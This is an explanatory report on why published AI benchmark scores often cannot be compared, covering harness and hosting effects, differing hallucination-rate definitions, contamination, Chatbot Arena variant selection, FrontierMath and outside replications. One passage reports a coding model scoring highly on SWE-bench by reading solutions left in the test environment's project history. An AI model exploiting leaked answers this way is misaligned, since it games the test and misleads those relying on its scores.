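|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 tasks; average of 4 runs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks; tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
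| Claude 4 | 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |
| Gemini 3 | apparently 500 tasks; tools for running commands, handling files and submitting answers; average of 10 runs |

OpenAI kept to its 477 tasks for later models, so its scores never covered exactly the same tasks as those of developers that ran all 500. Anthropic changed its test set-up at nearly every release. Its safety document for Opus 4.6 compared several of its models in one table, although apparently only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tested with the same set-up.

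The number of runs matters least. Averaging over more runs makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the standard error is 0.5 points for an average of 4 runs and 0.2 for an average of 25. Two equally good models, one averaged over 4 runs and the other over 25, would then rarely differ by more than about a point by chance.

Taking a vote among several attempts, by contrast, can raise the score. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI reported o1's score using the most common of 64 answers and o3's using the most common of 8. For GPT-5, it apparently dropped the vote and gave the model tools. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in all the others. The majority answer from 5 attempts will be right 68% of the time, and the majority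 answer from 65 attempts about 95% of the time. The score without a vote is more relevant to a buyer whose staff will ask each question once.

Leaving out tasks can also change a score, but a reader can calculate the limits of the change. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved all 11 of its missing tasks, its score would be 2.2 points higher than if it had failed them all. For the 23 tasks OpenAI left out, the difference is 4.6 points.

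A reader can't calculate any such limit for tools and reasoning. Anthropic switched reasoning on between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a reader can't tell from the two scores how much of any improvement came from the newer model. The harness can matter just as much. Batzner and colleagues cite a case in which different harnesses gave the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on the knowledge test MMLU.

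Developers may have good reasons for such changes. A new model may work best with different tools, or some runs may fail shortly before a launch. Developers could still keep their scores comparable by also running the previous model under the new conditions and publishing both results.

### One name for several measures

Two developers can run the same tasks under the same conditions and still publish figures that can't be compared, if they use one name for different metrics. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Testers add up the model's prediction errors, divide by the length of the text and take the exponential. Some measure length in words and others in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and the older OPT-6.7B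 has 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Comparing OPT's token figure with Llama's word figure would put Llama ahead by 2.1, when its lead per token is 5.4.

"Hallucination rate" is likely to mislead more buyers. It usually refers to how often a system gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, but testers can divide the number of false answers by different totals. Suppose that two systems face the same 1,000 questions:

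| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 150 |
| Declined to answer | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 16% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 75% |

B has the lower hallucination rate if wrong answers are divided by all questions or all attempts, but A has the lower rate if they are divided by the questions that the system didn't answer correctly. Each vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the lower rate. But B gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice for a buyer with questions like these, however harmful a wrong answer is.

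The rate that favours A describes what a system does when it doesn't know the answer. This becomes more important when the buyer's questions are harder than those in the test. If $a$ is the share of questions that a system answers correctly and $h$ is its rate of wrong answers among the rest, then its share of wrong answers among all questions is

$$w = h(1-a)$$

Suppose A would answer 30% of the buyer's own questions correctly and B 50%, with $h$ unchanged at 50% for A and 75% for B. A would give wrong answers to 35% of them and B to 37.5%. B would still be right more often, but a buyer for whom wrong answers are very harmful might now choose A.

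Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. It calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of all questions that Astra answers wrongly is lower than 59%, because it answers some correctly. If it answered 60% correctly, for example, it would answer 59% of the remaining 40% wrongly, or about 24% of all questions. A buyer comparing these models should therefore ask for the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, which are enough to calculate these rates.

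## How far test conditions, test sets and selection can move a score

An unreported test setting matters to a buyer only if it could have changed the score much. Researchers can measure its effect by keeping the model fixed and changing only that setting. Some changes make no measurable difference, while others move a score by more than 40 percentage points.

### Prompts and hosting companies on question tests

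Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, because the common software libraries for this test use different instructions and default temperatures from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of 3 points, and Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it repeated a single set-up. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether prompt and temperature changed the score by a few points.

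The company hosting the model made far more difference. Many companies rent out access to the same open-weight models, and Epoch AI tested several of them, keeping everything else the same. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% on GPQA Diamond with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts refused requests when busy, returned empty answers or cut long ones short. Epoch AI retried up to three times and then counted the question as failed. It wouldn't normally publish a score with such errors, but customers of those hosts would run into them too. Anyone buying access to an open-weight model should therefore test it through the host they plan to use, especially if the model is new, since hosts served newer models worse.

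### The harness on agent tests

The harness has a large effect on agent tests, where the model works through many steps with tools. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness couldn't shorten a long record of the work or recover from errors. The improved one shortened the record and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

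| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Every model scored higher with each better harness, gaining 8.5 to 13 points in all. With the same harness, the models were at most 5 points apart, and each model came first once. The rankings are weak evidence, because 100 tasks can't separate models half a point apart. Zhang and colleagues also chose models for their similar scores, so the choice of model was bound to matter little.

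In a similar experiment, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three harnesses on 139 general-assistant questions that require web searches and reading files. Scores under the best and worst harnesses were 4 to 23 points apart, depending on the model and the difficulty. When Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions was 28 points. This contradicted a prediction Starace had published before the experiment, that stronger models would depend less on the harness. One harness had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gaps. Even three identical harnesses would show a gap by chance, because the difference between best and worst can't be negative. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may be due to chance alone.

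Very small experiments can produce large differences in scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by 26.7 points on customer-service tasks, but that was a difference of four tasks out of 15, each tried once.

The harness matters most when it is poorly suited to the work. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent tests, on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in a harness built for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. The differences among good coding harnesses are much smaller. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, lists Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the full benchmark as 76.8% and 77.6% in two public harnesses and 80.9% in Anthropic's own report. For Gemini 3 Pro, the public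 figure is 74.2% and the developer's is 76.2%. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so gaps this small may be partly due to chance.

### Which rankings survive a change of harness

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 30,859 test runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate which rankings would hold up under new conditions. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, from 0 to 1. For models tested on $n$ tasks in $k$ harnesses, it is

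$$R = \frac{L}{L + \dfrac{T}{n} + \dfrac{H}{k} + \dfrac{E}{nk}}$$

Here $L$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $T$ is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, $H$ is the variance from some suiting particular harnesses, and $E$ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks reduces every error term except the harness term. If $H$ is as large as $L$ and the testers use two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks they add. In the real data, even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

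Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems (a model with its harness), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. A company choosing between finished coding products can therefore trust a ranking of those products much more than a company choosing a model for its own software can trust a ranking of models.

### Why agent tests are less stable

In a question test, the model gets everything it needs in one prompt and answers once. In an agent test, the harness controls what the model sees at every step, which tools it has and what happens after an error. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't use information that the harness has removed.

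Small differences in accuracy per step also build up over long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 61% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time will finish 36%. A harness that catches mistakes can recover many of the lost tasks, which may be why checking and retrying helped all three of Zhang and colleagues' models.

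### Effort and number of attempts

The benefit of more reasoning effort can depend on the harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from medium to maximum raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning, the same change raised it only from 98.4% to 98.6%, and TNW reports that Astra reached 96.7% with reasoning effort switched off. The standard run also cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090), because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

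Counting attempts differently can change scores even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple prompts in groups of four close variants. Across 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once on a group exceeded the rate of succeeding consistently across repeated tries and variants by 7.6 to 80.1 points. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on consistency. Some drop is inevitable, since a system that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. A buyer who plans to leave a system unattended needs the consistency figure.

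### Whether a shared harness is fair

OpenAI argues that comparing models on the same generic harness can handicap some of them. It trains its models to reuse their earlier private reasoning. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded that reasoning, so it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions unlike those of its training.

But if each developer chooses its own harness, the scores also reflect how much work went into the harness. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. ARC Prize's policy is to report both kinds of result separately because they "answer different evaluation questions." Epoch AI similarly recommends using a shared harness to compare models, and testing leading commercial products to find out the most that current AI can do. Zhang and colleagues recommend that testers run at least two models in at least two harnesses, so readers can see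 whether the ranking changes.

This seems right, provided that readers compare results from setups like the one they will use. A company that will use Codex should look at results from Codex, and a company that will build its own harness should look for results from a similar one.

### How testers detect contamination

A model that has seen the test questions can score too high even when the test conditions are fair. For example, a model that can solve 60% of a test by skill and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of it will score 64%.

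One check for contamination is to compare scores on old questions with scores on new or private ones. OpenAI did this with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on recent flaws. The two sets must be equally hard, or the testers must know how they differ. ARC Prize's public tasks are easier than its private ones in the first version of its benchmark and harder in the third. Before it verifies an outside submission, ARC Prize allows a gap between public and private scores of up to 10 points on the first version, 15 on the third, and 3 on the second, where the sets match closely. Contamination that raised a score by a few points could easily go unnoticed on the first and third versions.

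Testers can also rewrite questions, changing the names, numbers or wording while keeping the difficulty the same. A model that has only memorised the original answer will then fail, but models can also fail because they are inconsistent. Google DeepMind wrote new questions for Humanity's First Exam, and models were still unreliable across close variants. A drop in score after rewriting is therefore better evidence of contamination if it is larger than the drop between two new versions of the same question.

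Where researchers can search a model's training data, they can compare its scores on test questions that have near-copies in the data with its scores on those that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two sets of short programming exercises. Performance on the exercises most and least similar to the training data differed by 32% to 62.5%. Some of this gap probably comes from difficulty, since common kinds of code are easier to write and more likely to have near-copies.

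The most direct check is to ask models to recite the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the descriptions and solutions of SWE-bench Verified tasks and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the solution, including line numbers. GPT-5 could have given the answers away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled, so the result can't be used to estimate how many points recall added to a score.

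### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers filter an older set of tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 tries, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

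If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6% on the full 500. The best published score was already 80.9%. When scores are this close to the limit, memorised answers to faulty tasks can decide which model leads. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points in total.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for doing so, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. The top score of 80.9% did match Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 also recalled solutions, and the faults OpenAI described are specific enough for others to check.

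OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 27.4% broken, and human engineers found 34.1%. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, but Ganhotra points out that it didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate scores with the broken tasks removed.

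A model can also find the answers during the test. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, a developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including changes made after the bug report. The model had read the solutions there. This problem is easy to fix, unlike memorisation, because testers can delete the later history and run the test again.

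### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on users' votes. A user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models. They found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the rating of the one they chose. In contests sampled between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

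In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants. By the best-of-$n$ formula, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants and the second about 65. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on the assumed spread between variants, which was one of LMArena's main objections in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of only about 11 points with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests, and LMArena adds that the lead fades as new votes come in.

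Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live leaderboard. Two identical copies of one Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who is allowed to keep the higher rating still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

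*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena, distinguishes picking a lucky variant from picking a better one, and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. LMArena's case is strong where luck is concerned, because new votes correct for it. But new votes won't remove the advantage of a variant chosen because Arena's voters like its style. Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that LMArena's first response skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish the best.

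A buyer benefits from such a choice only if they share the voters' taste and can get the winning variant, which apparently wasn't possible with Llama 4. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, but it puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely explanation: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users received. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the resulting rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

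Developers also receive users' requests from the contests and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

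### Benchmarks that developers make themselves

A developer that writes its own benchmark chooses the tasks, the metric and the competitors. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, where the company reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI didn't publish rivals' scores or describe the tasks. Such a test may track progress between a developer's own models, but buyers can't use it to choose between developers.

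Google DeepMind tested its own and rival models on Humanity's First Exam, which it released in November 2026, and published the results although its own models didn't win. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4% on consistency, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. DeepMind kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Two of those models were Google's, including the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this rule may have worked against Google.

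A buyer can trust a benchmark more when its developer publishes results that show its own model losing, but can't tell from one such case how often developers withhold tests that their rivals win. DeepMind released about 20% of its benchmark's prompts and kept the rest private. Rivals can't see the private prompts, but Google can, so the benchmark isn't a held-out test for Google's own models.

### The effects by type of test

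The experiments used different models and tasks, so the order within each type is only approximate.

| Type of test | What changed | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Prompt and temperature, GPQA Diamond | 6 points, within chance |
| Questions | Success at least once or every time, Humanity's First Exam | 7.6–80.1 points |
| Questions | Hosting company, GPQA Diamond | about 40 points or more |
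| Agent tasks | Reasoning effort from medium to maximum, ARC-AGI-3 | 0.2 or 24 points, depending on harness |
| Agent tasks | Public or developer's harness, SWE-bench Verified | 2–4 points |
| Agent tasks | Model, with the harness fixed, 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 2.5–5 points |
| Agent tasks | Harness, same 100 tasks | 8.5–13 points |
| Agent tasks | Harness, GAIA | 4–28 points |
| Agent tasks | Coding or general harness, 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
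| Agent tasks | Older or recent software flaws, ExploitBench | 61 points, perhaps partly from difficulty |
| Human votes | Best of 50 identical variants, Chatbot Arena | about 11 rating points, fading |
| Human votes | Two versions of one model, Chatbot Arena | 38 rating points |

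## What happens when outsiders repeat the developers' tests

On one of the best-known question tests, outsiders got nearly the same results as developers, even though test conditions can change a score greatly.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, with scores from its own runs. It took one model from each of eight developers and divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score:

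$$z = \frac{\text{developer's score} - \text{Epoch AI's score}}{SE}$$

A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 would count as a significant difference. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance separates the two scores.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | SE | Gap | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
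| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a test of one model at a time would flag a developer's score only if it was about 4 to 6 points above Epoch AI's, so it could miss smaller overestimates.

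Pooling the models gives a more sensitive check. Six of the eight scores from developers were higher than Epoch AI's, which would happen by chance about one time in seven. The developers' scores average 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.0 and a 95% interval from −1.2 to 2.5. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so the figure for Mistral Large came from a third party whose result Mistral endorsed. Without that model, the mean gap is 1.1 points with the same standard error, and the interval reaches 3.1. The comparison rules out large inflation on this test, but not inflation of a point or two.

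There is slight evidence that a gap of about one point is real. Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect which questions are in the test. The developers used the same questions, so much of that error should cancel out when the two sets of scores are compared, as it does in Miller's task-by-task comparisons. Without Mistral, the seven gaps have a standard deviation of only about 1.0 point, which would put the standard error of their mean at 0.4. A mean of 1.1 would then be hard to explain by chance, although seven models are very few. Developers could produce such a gap honestly, because they know the best settings for their own models.

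GPQA Diamond is also a test on which outsiders' scores should easily agree with developers' scores. The questions are multiple-choice, the model needs no tools, and when Epoch AI varied the prompts and temperatures, it found no effect it could distinguish from chance.

### Why a larger comparison found frequent disagreement

In Evaluation Cards, the database of published results, organisations' scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 51.9% of the 181 cases that Reuel and colleagues could compare. None of Epoch AI's eight gaps would have exceeded that threshold.

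The two results are compatible, partly because they come from different tests run in different ways. Epoch AI ran one question-answering test with controlled settings. The database covers hundreds of benchmarks, including agent tests, and accepts scores regardless of the prompt, harness or answer length each organisation used.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem on a test. With 500 problems, two runs will differ by more than 5 points only about 5% of the time. With 30 problems, as on some mathematics tests, a difference of two answers is 6.7 points, and two runs will differ by more than the threshold about 63% of the time. Real runs vary less, because models solve some problems every time and others never. But many of the flagged differences on short tests could still be noise.

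The 51.9% counts differences in either direction, including some between two outsiders, so it doesn't measure how much developers exaggerate. It also depends heavily on the denominator. Among all pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from more than one party, only 7.2% had a difference above the threshold, probably because the results for many of those pairs had no metric in common. A buyer can conclude that two scores reported under the same benchmark name often aren't comparable, but not that the developer's score is the wrong one.

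### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known large gap between a developer's score and an outsider's comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which OpenAI paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising when it published this account. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

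Many of the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose it publicly, which OpenAI gave only ahead of announcing its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the connection emerged on 20 December 2024, the same day OpenAI presented o3 with a score of 25.2%, compared with about 2% for other models. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open with its contributors.

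OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, suggests that this may have differed from OpenAI's result because OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3 and because the set of problems had since changed. The amount of computing differed too. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying the previous December that OpenAI's higher result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 had a great deal of computing power for each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

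The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the earlier set had 180 problems and the later one 290. A system that scored 25.2% on the earlier set solved about 45 problems. If the later set kept all 180 and the system failed every added problem, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The remaining difference must come from the model, the computing power or the way OpenAI ran the test.

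There is good evidence that the model had changed. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness. ARC Prize had tested the preview on its own puzzles, and *Nobody’s Perfect* quotes its statement that every released version of o3 used less computing than the preview. More computing raised the preview's score on those puzzles from 76% with a low compute setting to 88% once the limits were lifted, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

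OpenAI's access to the problems raised a different suspicion, that its models might do better on problems whose solutions it had. Epoch AI later used the held-out problems to check this for newer models. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 hardest problems that OpenAI had access to, and 10 of the 20 that it didn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a similar comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

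| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% | 55% |

Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. OpenAI's access therefore seems to have given these two models no large advantage, unless the held-out problems happened to be easier. We can't tell from these results what happened with o3 in December 2024.

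A buyer in 2025 who took 25.2% as the score of the o3 on sale would have been badly wrong. OpenAI had mentioned the extra computing, but it couldn't yet describe the released model because it hadn't finished it. Any score for a prerelease model is provisional until someone tests the released one.

### Launch figures that changed within hours

An outsider who wants to check a developer's score also has to know which score to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra to follow how the numbers changed on 3 and 4 September:

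| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so for a while its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to almost 20. Other changes raised the scores of Anthropic's two models on a health benchmark by 1.5 and 1.9 points. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

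In one of the changes, OpenAI appears to have chosen among several correct results. A draft it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort. The higher one was the best result at any of six effort levels, and OpenAI states on the page that this is what it reports. ARC Prize ran the tests itself, so an outside party had confirmed both figures.

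Outsiders can't check the hallucination rate in the same way, because OpenAI measured it on an internal test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that OpenAI's safety document didn't even give the number of questions. The nearest outside figure is the 59% that Artificial Analysis measured for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is much higher than OpenAI's 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis uses different questions and counts only those that the model failed to answer correctly. If OpenAI counts false answers as a share of all questions, a model with a 59% rate under Artificial Analysis' definition would score 4.2% on any test where it got about 93% of the questions right. A buyer therefore can't tell from these two figures whether OpenAI's number is too low.

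Artificial Analysis' best-known figure is its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests and so has no direct counterpart in a developer's launch table. SemiAnalysis notes that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the index in August 2026. An index score helps a buyer rank models but doesn't confirm or refute any of the developer's own scores.

### Outside runs of coding tests

On coding tests, outsiders' scores have mostly been a few points lower than developers'. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and Chinese models, including on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI (2026) measured 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 on that test, while Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 80.8% and labels the score as Anthropic's own. For Claude Mythos Preview, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 89.6%, and Steel.dev lists 93.9% without explicitly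 attributing it to Anthropic.

The 1.8-point gap for Opus 4.6 could be chance, but the 4.3-point gap for Mythos probably isn't, because it is about three times CAISI's standard error of 1.4. CAISI states that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, its harness and its limit on how much text a model may process per task. A model can reach that limit before finishing a task it would otherwise have solved. CAISI used only 489 of the 500 tasks, but this explains almost none of the Mythos gap. Even if Mythos had solved all 11 missing tasks in Anthropic's run, removing them would lower its 93.9% score by only about 0.1 points.

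Epoch AI's own scores were once too low for similar reasons. In February 2026 it gave its version of the test a better harness, better environments and higher token limits, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores improved significantly. At least part of the earlier gap between Epoch AI's scores and developers' therefore came from Epoch AI's set-up rather than from exaggeration by developers.

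Outsiders' results can also differ greatly from each other. CAISI measured 73.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 96.4% for "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813", apparently a version from August, using the public harness Mini-SWE-agent. The two figures don't show how much of the 23-point difference comes from the newer model and how much from the set-up. A buyer who overlooked the "0813" could wrongly conclude that one of the testers had made a serious mistake.

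Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, counted 100 models on the popular SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of the website LLM Stats in June 2026. Only one score, Claude Fable 5's 95.0%, had been independently verified, by Vals AI.

### Chinese models in the US government's tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that outsiders can reproduce a developer's score and still reach a different overall conclusion. DeepSeek's reported results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the GPQA Diamond score DeepSeek had reported. But on CAISI's full set of tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

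| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

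DeepSeek's model is level or ahead in the first three rows and at least 14 points behind in the last three. DeepSeek hadn't reported results for any of the last three tests. It may have left them out because the results were poor, or it may never have run them. It couldn't have run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them for their results.

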